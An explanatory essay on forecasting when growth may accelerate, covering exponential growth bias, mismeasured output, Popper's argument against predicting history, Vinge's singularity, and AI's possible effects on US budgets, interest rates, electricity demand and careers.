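*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear when judging it by intuition. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the bias in 1975 by asking people to continue a growing series without calculating. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

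Timmers and Wagenaar's 1977 follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, includes a typical series in which an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. The index grows by a factor of about 2.72 every year, so if the trend continues, it will reach 22,026 five years later.

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described people's answers well. If the true series is *y* = *e*ᵇˣ, each year's value is *e*ᵇ times the last. People answer as if the yearly multiplier were:

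*αe*^(*βb*)

Here *α* is usually close to 1, and *β* is the share of the true growth that people take into account. For most participants, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, *b* is 1, so someone with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. That person predicts about 400, less than 2% of the correct answer. Someone who sees a graph, with *β* = 0.04, predicts about 180.

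*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) found that more data did not improve people's extrapolations of exponential series. People seemed to apply their growth factor consistently, but it was too small from the start.

A low answer can be reasonable, because real growth often levels off and a person who sees five numbers may sensibly expect the next five to rise more slowly. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), removed this reason for a low answer by telling people the growth rate. They asked 99 students at the University of California, San Diego, how much money would build up in a retirement account with fixed monthly deposits and a fixed interest rate. Half the students had to guess, and the other half were given a calculator or scratch paper and told to use it.

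A person who deposits $400 a month at 10% interest will have about $2.4 million after forty years. Students' median guess was $223,000, and the median answer among those who calculated was even lower, at $211,200. Most of them had added up forty years of deposits and then added 10% once. Across all 16 questions, an average of 90% of the students gave answers that were too low. Yet everyone who had used a calculator or paper thought they would have been less accurate without it.

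Linear thinking causes much larger errors when growth is fast. Over twenty years of 3% growth, the error is small. At 30%, someone who adds 30% of the economy's starting size each year will expect it to become 7 times as large, when the correct figure is 190 times.

The bias may also affect people's finances. Stango and Zinman used surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Nearly everyone gave too low a rate, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. But McKenzie and Liersch point out that people who understand exponential growth might still make these errors if they forget that the balance falls with each payment. Because it does, $200 in charges on this loan implies a rate of about 35%, not 20%.

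### What reduces the error

The COVID-19 pandemic made the problem more urgent to study. In March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and most of its shops were closed, Schonger and Sele surveyed 459 university students from outside science and engineering for *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). Each student read one of four descriptions of the same epidemic in a country with 974 infections.

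| Description of growth | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

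Students made more accurate estimates when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates, and did better still when asked for a date. The same was true when they judged the benefit of measures that would slow growth to 9% a day. These measures would prevent about 985,000 infections in 30 days, but the median estimate among students who saw growth rates was 8,600. Students who saw doubling times and were asked how much time the measures would gain gave the correct median answer, 50 days. Convenient numbers may partly explain this accuracy, since 30 days is exactly ten doublings of three days each.

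Timmers and Wagenaar had found another remedy in 1977, which was to present growth as a falling series. For example, a growing population can be shown as a shrinking area of land per person. They gave 35 students in Utrecht a set of falling series, with 30 seconds for each. Students who had to predict a value typically took more than half of the true rate of change into account, compared with about a fifth for rising series. The best quarter of them predicted accurately. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested that a falling series helps because its early figures already cover most of the distance to the answer, and it cannot go below zero.

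The way data are presented also affects how well people predict exponential growth. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that people made smaller errors when they saw past infections as numbers instead of a graph. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants made much smaller errors with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one.

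Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it. Schonger and Sele found that students who expected others to make the mistake still made it themselves, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with an advanced education in mathematics show the bias. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people strongly overestimate how accurate their answers are.

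A planning department that uses a spreadsheet will avoid the arithmetical error, though its managers may still reject a correct result because it looks absurd. The bias also can't easily explain the economists' cautious forecasts about AI, because the survey asked them for yearly growth rates and didn't require them to compound those rates. People who make no arithmetical mistakes can still be wrong about whether growth will continue, as von Foerster and his colleagues were.

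### When the unit of measurement stops fitting

Statisticians measure the growth of output by dividing total spending by a price index, which tracks how much prices have risen. This removes inflation, but it works well only if the index follows the price of the thing people actually want. The economist William Nordhaus tested this with lighting. People buy candles, lamps, fuel and electricity to get light, which Nordhaus could measure directly and compare across the centuries.

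Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of light itself back to Babylonian times and compared it with a traditional price index for lighting. Since the start of the nineteenth century, the traditional index had overstated the growth in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, and so had understated the growth in the output of light by the same factor.

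Suppose a $1 candle gives 100 units of light and a new $1 lamp gives 200. Statisticians track the price of candles until lamps replace them, and then track the price of lamps. They record no change in price, although the price of light has halved. If people spend $100 on lighting both before and after the switch, measured output stays the same while the amount of light doubles.

The error can become huge without being noticeable in any one year. Spread evenly over about 190 years, a factor of 900 to 1,600 is only 3.6% to 4% a year. Over twenty years, the index would miss slightly more than a doubling in the amount of light. A forecaster who extrapolated measured spending on lighting could have predicted that spending correctly for decades without knowing how much brighter homes and streets would become.

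Lighting is only one service, and it improved unusually fast. A barber today cuts hair only a little faster than a barber in 1800, so Nordhaus's result does not mean that statisticians have understated the growth of the whole economy by anywhere near a factor of 900. He concluded only that they may have understated it significantly.

This uncertainty slightly weakens the evidence for two centuries of steady growth. But if true growth had always been two percentage points above measured growth, any acceleration would still have appeared in the measurements. Measured growth could have stayed steady while true growth accelerated only if the error grew over time. This could have happened if new goods became a larger share of what people buy, but Nordhaus's figures for lighting don't show whether they did.

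### What a twenty-year forecast of output means

In the published version of the study, Nordhaus observes that most of today's consumption includes items that nobody produced in 1800, some of which nobody had thought of. A twenty-year forecast has a milder form of the same problem. At 3% growth, the economy will be 1.8 times its present size in 2046, but people won't necessarily have 1.8 times as much of everything they have now.

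Statisticians calculate the figure by comparing each year's goods with the previous year's and multiplying the results. Each comparison is reasonable if most goods are on sale in both years, even if hardly any are on sale in both the first year and the last. A direct comparison between distant years may have no clear answer. Nobody in 1800 could buy antibiotics, for example, so there is no 1800 price to compare with today's.

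How soon this becomes a problem depends on how quickly new goods replace old ones. Suppose the share of spending that goes to goods available in 2026 shrinks by a constant proportion each year:

| Yearly shift of spending to new goods | Share of 2046 spending on goods that existed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

If more than about 3.4% of spending shifts to new goods each year, goods that do not yet exist will account for most spending in 2046. Ian Morris argued that very fast growth could not simply produce more of what exists now, so it would probably make spending shift faster. A forecast of 30% growth for twenty years therefore has a less precise meaning than a forecast of 3%, whether or not it is right.

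Output is still a useful measure for some purposes. A finance ministry, for instance, needs to know whether tax revenue will cover interest on its debts, and both are sums of money. But total output tells a city little about how people will live and travel. The city can instead forecast physical quantities, such as electricity use, passenger journeys or litres of water. These units will mean the same in 2046, but the quantities may no longer matter. For example, a perfect forecast of candle sales would have done little to help anyone plan street lighting for 1950.

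### Predicting ideas that nobody has had

Even with correct arithmetic and lasting units, forecasters cannot allow for an invention they have never thought of. The philosopher Karl Popper based a general argument on this point in *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant theories that claim to predict human history from its laws, patterns or trends. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in steps, of which these are the core:

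1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, which can calculate the future position of a planet. He argued that the growth of scientific knowledge strongly influences history and cannot be predicted, mainly because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Forecasters who could state the content of a future discovery and give good grounds for it would already have made the discovery.

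McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. McDonough's second example is Karl Marx, whose prediction that capitalism would collapse itself added to knowledge. Capitalists could read Marx, learn about the weaknesses he described and act to correct them.

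In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined two people in the Stone Age discussing the future. One predicts that someone will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the first describes its rim, spokes, hub and axle. The first person has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years.

### How far the argument reaches

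Popper's opening premise is hard to deny, but knowledge affects some parts of history more than others. Everyone who will be forty in 2046 is already alive. A new medicine or a war could change how many of them survive, but no invention can increase the number of people born in 2006. Popper accepted this limit, claiming only that we can't predict historical developments to the extent that they depend on the growth of knowledge. He also allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of the effects of a tax cut.

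Popper's reasoning supports his second premise only if the premise means that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge. It doesn't show that nobody can predict anything else about that knowledge, such as how quickly it will grow. Forecasters successfully extrapolated the density of computer chips for decades without knowing which manufacturing methods would come next. Herman Kahn recommended extrapolation for this reason, and the tests on technology costs showed that it often works.

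Forecasters can therefore predict a measure without knowing which inventions will change it, but this works best when progress comes from many small inventions, so that the failure of any one hardly affects the total. The method also needs an existing series of measurements, and no series of explosive power in the 1930s gave any sign of the nuclear bomb. The measure may also leave out what people most need to know. A correct forecast of chip density made in 1990 would not have described social media or its effects on elections.

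MacIntyre's example depends on how much detail the prediction contains. Describing a wheel fully is most of the work of inventing it, since anyone with wood and tools can then try to make one. But someone could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them, without knowing how. Most modern technologies also take a long time to get from an idea to a working machine. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He had no design for one, and his prediction that it would probably exist by the end of the century was too early.

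If Bostrom is right that the technologies that will matter most in fifteen years probably already exist as prototypes, missing concepts may therefore be a fairly small problem for the first fifteen years of a twenty-year plan. The argument from missing ideas applies more strongly to the last five years and to the uses people will find for existing technologies.

Popper's argument has come up again in a dispute over longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, defends Popper against several objections from the researcher Max Daniel. Daniel had argued that some long-run prediction is possible, as astronomy and climate science show, so the question is whether a particular project needs impossible predictions. That question is also a good test for ordinary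 plans. A reservoir needs forecasts of rainfall and population, which depend only partly on new knowledge, whereas a twenty-year plan for a medical school depends much more on discoveries that nobody has made.

The researcher Anders Sandberg also thinks Popper's criticism goes too far. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) considers which kinds of prediction are possible and how researchers could study the long-run future using claims that evidence can refute. Predictions about broad features are the most promising. For example, "World population will be below 12 billion in 2046" contains no claim about future ideas, and anyone will be able to check it. However, the safest predictions are often the least useful to a planner.

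### When expectation parts from experience

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued in *Futures Past* (1979) that people in Europe's farming communities once based their expectations almost entirely on the experience of earlier generations. Tools and methods changed so slowly that parents could teach their children most of what they would need to know. Many Christians did expect a radically different future, but only in the next world or at the end of this one, so this belief hardly affected what they expected from next year's harvest.

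According to Koselleck, people's expectations diverged from their experience in the modern period, especially between about 1750 and 1850. Political revolutions and new technology gave them reason to expect a future unlike anything they had known. He found evidence in language. The word "revolution", for instance, once suggested a return to an earlier state, as in a planet's revolution, but came to mean a break with the past. The old belief that history teaches people how to live also lost much of its force, because it assumed that similar situations would recur.

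Differences in the pace of growth make Koselleck's account plausible. In Hanson's farming regime, the world economy grew by only about 3% in forty years, too little for anyone to notice in a working life. At 3% a year, it more than triples over forty years. But Koselleck relied heavily on the writings of educated Europeans, so his evidence shows how they came to talk about the future and is less informative about what most people expected or how often they were right.

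Trend extrapolation partly closes the gap that Koselleck described. People who have lived with steady progress can expect the future to differ from the present about as much as the present differs from the past. If the pace of change then rises, even that experience becomes a poor guide. A sixty-year-old manager who has seen four decades of 3% growth has no comparable memory of 10% growth.

### Vinge's limit on foresight

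The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought foresight would soon reach a much harder limit. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

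Vinge compared this change with the rise of humans. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A more intelligent machine would speed this up again, and could build still more intelligent machines even faster. Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two later.

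Vinge thought that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the effects. They had once been able to set their stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He described this as "an opaque wall across the future".

He based his date largely on extrapolating improvements in computer hardware. That trend only had to hold until the singularity, the point at which he expected trends to stop being useful. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s. His dates still look reasonable in late 2026, since the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027.

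Vinge's argument combines the claim that change will be very fast with the claim that people won't be able to understand it, but either could be true without the other. If machines only copied and improved known technologies, the world could change very quickly in ways that people could follow. A machine much more intelligent than any person might be hard to predict even if it changed the world slowly.

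The claim about understanding closely resembles MacIntyre's argument. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program, because anyone who could would play just as well. But the weak player can be very confident that the program will win. When a system is more intelligent than its observers, they can predict its results more easily than its methods, as long as they know its goal. Observers know the goal in chess but may not know a future AI system's goal, and the goals of competing companies and governments would also affect the result.

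Even a vastly more intelligent machine would have to obey the laws of physics, and would need energy, materials and time to build things, so we can make some predictions without understanding its ideas. Suppose the world economy grows by 30% a year for twenty years, and energy use grows at the same rate. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillions of watts), so by the end it would use about 3,800 terawatts. Today's solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity. To average 3,800 terawatts over day and night, they would have to cover about two thirds of the Earth's land.

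Such growth could still happen, but only if the economy used far less energy for each dollar of output or got its energy from nuclear fusion or from panels in space. Each of these would require visible changes in factories, power stations or launch sites. At 3% growth, the same calculation gives less than 1% of the land, so energy supply would not rule out the familiar trend. Physical limits therefore allow a very wide range of futures over twenty years, although they show what some of the more extreme ones would require.

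## Where twenty-year plans depend on trends

A wrong forecast does harm only when someone acts on it. How much a change of pace can harm a plan depends on how heavily the plan's result relies on a trend, how hard the plan is to reverse, and whether an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate. A city relies heavily on a forecast of passenger numbers whether it leases buses for three years or digs a metro tunnel, but it can correct a mistake only with the buses, when the lease ends.

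When a shortage costs more than a surplus, planners need to know how high demand could go as well as its most likely level. If each unit of missing capacity costs a town three times as much as each unused unit, for example, the town minimizes its expected costs by building enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. Trend forecasts estimate the upper range of demand poorly because their error ranges leave out the chance that the trend will break.

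### Growth assumptions in US pensions and budgets

The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, project its finances 75 years ahead. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* uses three sets of assumptions, and the middle set is their best estimate. Productivity here means output per hour worked.

| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run productivity growth per year | 1.33% | 1.63% | 1.93% |
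| Growth in output per year, 2025–2035 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Growth in output per year after 2035 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Size of the economy after 20 years (start = 1) | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.65 |

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains why the assumed long-run rates of productivity growth are unchanged from the 2025 report. The agency's actuaries consider long historical trends the best basis for the assumption, and productivity grew by 1.60% a year between 1969 and 2019. They see an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity growth or for how long. If AI raises growth for a time, they say, that will help bring it up from its slow recent rate to the long-run average they already assume.

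The actuaries therefore treat AI as a reason to expect the old trend to continue. Their reasoning follows Herman Kahn's case for extrapolation, but it doesn't account for a technology that speeds up innovation.

The trustees' range is also narrow for a twenty-year plan. Productivity grew by 2.78% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.28% from 1973 to 1995. Over 75 years, fast and slow periods may largely cancel out, but a twenty-year plan could fall entirely within one of them. Under the trustees' assumptions, output per hour rises by between 30% and 47% in twenty years, while at the 1948–1973 rate it would rise by 73%. Part of that earlier growth came from workers leaving farms for more productive jobs, which can't happen again on the same scale. Even so, economists' median forecast is that output would grow by 3.5% a year if AI advances rapidly, well above the trustees' favourable case.

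Other official bodies assume different rates of productivity growth. In March 2025, the Congressional Budget Office projected growth of 1.32% a year between 2035 and 2055. The White House budget office projected 2.41% for 2035. Over twenty years, output per hour would rise by 30% at the first rate and 61% at the second.

CBO has since estimated that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2036, making the economy only about 1% more productive by then. Quartz quotes CBO as explaining that businesses take years to integrate such technologies, so "their effects are gradual". In its February outlook, CBO (2026) expected slow growth in the number of workers to offset some of the gain. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that CBO forecasts total growth of 1.8% a year through 2036, while the administration expects 3.0%.

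Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square that he would assume a larger boost from AI but didn't think anybody could know the real number.

The trustees have also raised their forecast of earnings growth through 2036 since last year because they expect productivity to grow faster, according to a June presentation by the Social Security Administration (2026). The higher forecast partly offsets their lower assumptions about births and immigration. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the offsetting assumptions unpersuasive. An uncertain productivity forecast can evidently make other problems in a projection look less serious.

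### Why faster growth might not rescue the budget

CBO expects US federal debt to rise from 101% of a year's output in 2026 to 175% in 2056. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that if AI added another 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy, output would be 10% larger than in CBO's forecast after twenty years and 16% larger after thirty. Debt would then be about 136% of output, 39 percentage points lower than CBO expects.

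About 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from public spending growing more slowly than output. Another two come from higher tax revenue relative to output, and the remaining seven come from the combined effect of higher output and higher interest rates on existing debt.

For example, a new retiree's pension reflects wage growth, but after that it rises only with prices. In the trustees' middle case, average wages outgrow prices by about 1.14% a year, so after twenty years of retirement a pension has fallen by 20% relative to wages. If wages outgrew prices by 4% a year, it would fall by 54%. The pension would buy as much as before, but retirees would be much poorer compared with everyone else and could vote for higher pensions.

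Congress might well respond by raising benefits. Dynan and her co-authors point out that revenue and most spending outside pensions and health care have shown no trend relative to output for decades. If that pattern continues, much of the improvement will disappear.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of output to 2%. But AI could also create new costs. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, and displaced workers might need support. Income could shift from wages to profits, which the government taxes less. Together with higher interest rates and more military spending, these effects could offset more than half the gain.

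CBO expects Social Security's retirement fund to run out of reserves in 2032, so faster growth in the 2040s would come too late to prevent that.

### Debt, growth and interest over twenty years

A government's primary budget is its revenue minus all its spending except interest. If the primary budget is in balance, the government borrows only to pay interest, so its debt grows at the interest rate. Whether the debt becomes easier to carry depends on how fast output grows. With interest rate *r* and growth rate *g*:

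next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) + primary deficit

The debt ratio and the primary deficit are both percentages of output. The two rates must both include inflation or both exclude it. The table starts from debt at 100% of output.

| Interest rate | Growth rate | Debt after 20 years, balanced primary budget | Debt after 20 years, primary deficit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
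| 4% | 4% | 100% | 140% |
| 4% | 6% | 68% | 102% |
| 6% | 6% | 100% | 140% |
| 6% | 4% | 146% | 195% |

With a balanced primary budget, two extra points of growth reduce the debt by almost a third. If interest rates rise by the same two points, that reduction disappears. The last column is closer to the position of the United States, where CBO expects primary deficits of around 2% of output over the long term, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. With deficits of that size, growth two points above the interest rate would only keep the debt roughly where it is.

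These results assume that a new interest rate applies to the whole debt at once. In practice, governments pay the old rate on existing bonds until those bonds mature. If growth rises to 6% immediately and the average interest rate climbs evenly from 4% to 6% over ten years, a government with a balanced primary budget ends up with debt of 92% of output.

The government can also end up worse off if interest rates rise before growth does. If rates rise to 6% now because investors expect faster growth, but that growth takes ten years to arrive, government debt reaches 121% of output and stays there.

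For a heavily indebted government, overestimating growth is more dangerous than underestimating it. If it plans for 4% growth and gets 6%, it will have taxed more or spent less than it needed to, and can reverse that later. But if it plans for 6% and gets 4%, it must raise taxes or cut spending after people have come to rely on its promises.

### Whether interest rates rise before growth does

Economic theory gives a reason to expect interest rates to rise in advance. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. With fewer savings on offer, lenders can charge more. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as:

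*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption, *ρ* measures people's impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by one percentage point.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates with data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about 0.5. Expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in interest rates, which must also depend on many other things.

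In the debt example, two extra points of growth would raise the interest rate from 4% to 5%, based on the average estimate. Debt would fall to 83% of output after twenty years instead of 68%, so the government would lose nearly half the gain. CBO is more pessimistic and expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does.

If investors expected growth of 30% a year, the same average estimate implies that long-term interest rates would rise by more than 13 percentage points. This extrapolates far beyond the data behind the estimate, but a rise of even half that size would be obvious. Halperin found no sign of one when he checked in March. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he puts the US thirty-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years but still within the historical range.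 He concludes that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, although he thinks it quite possible in the longer run.

Real interest rates have stayed high since then. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that the thirty-year US rate was near its highest in 18 years, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Heavy borrowing can raise rates even if investors expect ordinary growth. CBO (2026) expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade because the government has more debt and productivity is growing faster.

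Bond yields around the release of new AI models seem to contradict the theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US government bond yields (the returns investors demand for lending to the government) around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. They fell mainly around releases that led users of the forecasting website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

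On the simplest reading, each release lowered the consumption growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Investors may also have become less worried about a catastrophe, or less hopeful about a world of unlimited plenty. But Andrews and Farboodi describe other explanations that allow growth expectations to rise. AI might enrich people who save much of their income, which would push interest rates down. Faster growth might also make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

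Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, yet in March 2026 the thirty-year real rate was at its highest in two decades. Either other forces pushed rates up by more, or the effects of the releases overlapped or faded. A finance ministry therefore can't infer investors' growth forecasts directly from interest rates, and shouldn't assume its borrowing will stay cheap if growth speeds up.

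### How US utilities built too many power stations

From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, US electricity use grew by roughly 7% a year, doubling every decade. Utilities planned for this to continue. Planning this way had worked for a generation, and they had to decide early because a large power station could take ten years to build. After the oil crisis of 1973, energy prices rose, the economy slowed, and growth in electricity use fell to 2–3% a year.

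Forecasters took years to accept the change. Each year the industry's reliability council, NERC, published a ten-year forecast that tended to start lower and rise less steeply than the last. Plotted on one chart, the forecasts spread out like a fan, and the economists Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck called them "the NERC fan" in a 1985 paper. The International Energy Agency (IEA) later made the opposite error with its flat projections for solar power.

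A utility that built for 7% growth and got 2.5% would have had about 50% more capacity than it needed after ten years. Many utilities avoided this only by abandoning projects, including every nuclear reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Soaring construction costs and interest rates also contributed to these cancellations. The Washington Public Power Supply System started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time.

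Utilities were highly exposed in the first two ways. The right number of power stations depended almost entirely on the trend, and nobody could turn a half-built reactor into something else. Customers often paid for the mistake through higher prices, which gave them another reason to use less electricity.

### The opposite risk today

US electricity demand hardly grew in the fifteen years after 2005. A utility that extended that trend today could build too little capacity, because data centres have become a large new source of demand. The IEA projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April,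 so the projection implies growth of roughly 16% a year.

The projection ends in 2030, sixteen years before the end of a plan for 2046. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 16% a year, they would need around 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2046, about a third of the electricity the world generates now. If growth slowed to 3% after 2030, they would need about 1,600. A new gas-fired power station could still be running in 2046, so a company that builds one is taking a risk on demand in years that the projection doesn't cover.

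The IEA also warns that developers will not build every data centre they have planned. Projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and grid connection delays and shortages of chip components and power equipment are holding back growth. A developer may apply to several utilities and build in only one place. If each utility treats the application as firm demand, they will collectively plan for the same data centre several times.

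Some utilities are more exposed than the global total suggests. Even 1,000 terawatt-hours is only about 3% of the world's present electricity supply, a manageable addition if spread widely. But a utility in Northern Virginia faces a much larger relative increase, and its forecast may depend on the decisions of a few companies.

If the utility builds too little, data centres have to wait and other customers may face higher prices or, at worst, power cuts. If it builds too much, households may pay for idle equipment for decades, though a shortage can do more damage in a single year. Whether building too much is the worse error depends partly on the contract, because a developer that must pay for its connection even if the connection goes unused takes much of the risk away from households.

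### Choosing a career for the next forty years

Training is a large bet on a single occupation. An investor who isn't sure which industries will grow can buy shares in hundreds of companies, but few people can train for more than one or two careers. Workers can't sell their qualifications if those lose value, and ordinary insurance doesn't cover a lasting fall in an occupation's wages.

Suppose a course costs $100,000, including the wages a student gives up, and then adds $10,000 a year to earnings. Discounting future earnings by 3% a year makes them comparable with money today. On that basis, the course takes about twelve years to pay for itself. If the advantage lasts forty years, it is worth about $231,000 today, a gain of $131,000. If it lasts only ten years, it is worth about $85,000 and the student loses about $15,000.

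Avoiding the course is also a bet. If those are the only two possibilities, the course has a positive expected return when the forty-year outcome has more than about a 10% chance. If the alternative is that the advantage has disappeared by graduation, that chance must be above 43%. A university with thousands of graduates can expect roughly the average result, but each student gets only one outcome.

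Current evidence on young workers doesn't settle how likely each outcome is. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But the title of their study begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't see a general loss of jobs.

Two other studies find weaker effects. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something other than AI was reducing demand for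 them.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. They cover different countries, and hiring usually changes before total employment does. If a firm normally replaces a fifth of its staff each year and cuts hiring by 10%, its workforce shrinks by only 2% in the first year. The French result could therefore be an early stage of what the Stanford economists found in the United States, or it could reflect an ordinary slowdown that hit these occupations harder. Neither explanation is much help in predicting jobs in 2046, because AI will have very different abilities even by the 2030s, when a student starting a long course now will apply for work.

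Older research shows that a wrong choice can be hard to recover from. Dynan and colleagues describe studies in which people who lost jobs to technological change had larger long-term falls in earnings than people who lost them for other reasons. A decade after US telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of those operators were in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their employment levels, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs.

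The speed of the change largely determines who it harms. If people work for forty years and an occupation has equal numbers of every age, about 2.5% of its workers retire each year. Employers could halve the occupation over twenty years without dismissing anyone, by hiring no replacements, which would harm young people who had trained for it. If employers halved it in five years, retirements would cover only a quarter of the reduction, and the rest would have to come from dismissing mid-career workers.

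## Planning without a single forecast

Utilities, finance ministries and students can often name the trends they depend on, but there is no agreed probability that those trends will break. Several planning methods are meant to work without one. Planners look for a plan that would give acceptable results in many different futures, or one they can change as events unfold. But changing a plan takes time, and planners have less of it when the pace of change increases.

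### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer faces ordinary risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate from past claims roughly how many will, and set a price. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on a model or on probabilities for the outcomes. The definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, also includes disagreement about which outcomes are desirable. Growth over the next twenty years is deeply uncertain because researchers disagree about both the right model and the odds of an acceleration.

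The standard way to handle risk is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Lempert and colleagues accept that, when its assumptions hold, this is the only logically consistent way to decide. They object on practical grounds that experts regularly underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and that people in a dispute tend to choose probabilities that favour the policy they already want. For example, a data-centre developer and a consumer group would probably give a regulator different odds of rapid growth in electricity demand.

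### Scenario planning

Scenario planners write several different stories about the future and check their options against each one. The oil company Shell made the method famous. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, described a procedure that Lempert and colleagues summarise roughly as follows:

1. Name the decision, such as whether to build a factory.
2. List the outside factors that could make it succeed or fail, and the forces behind them.
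3. Rank these by how important and how uncertain they are.
4. Build three or four scenarios around the forces that rank highest, and give each a plausible story and a memorable name.
5. Check how each option would turn out in each scenario, and choose early signs that would show which scenario is arriving.

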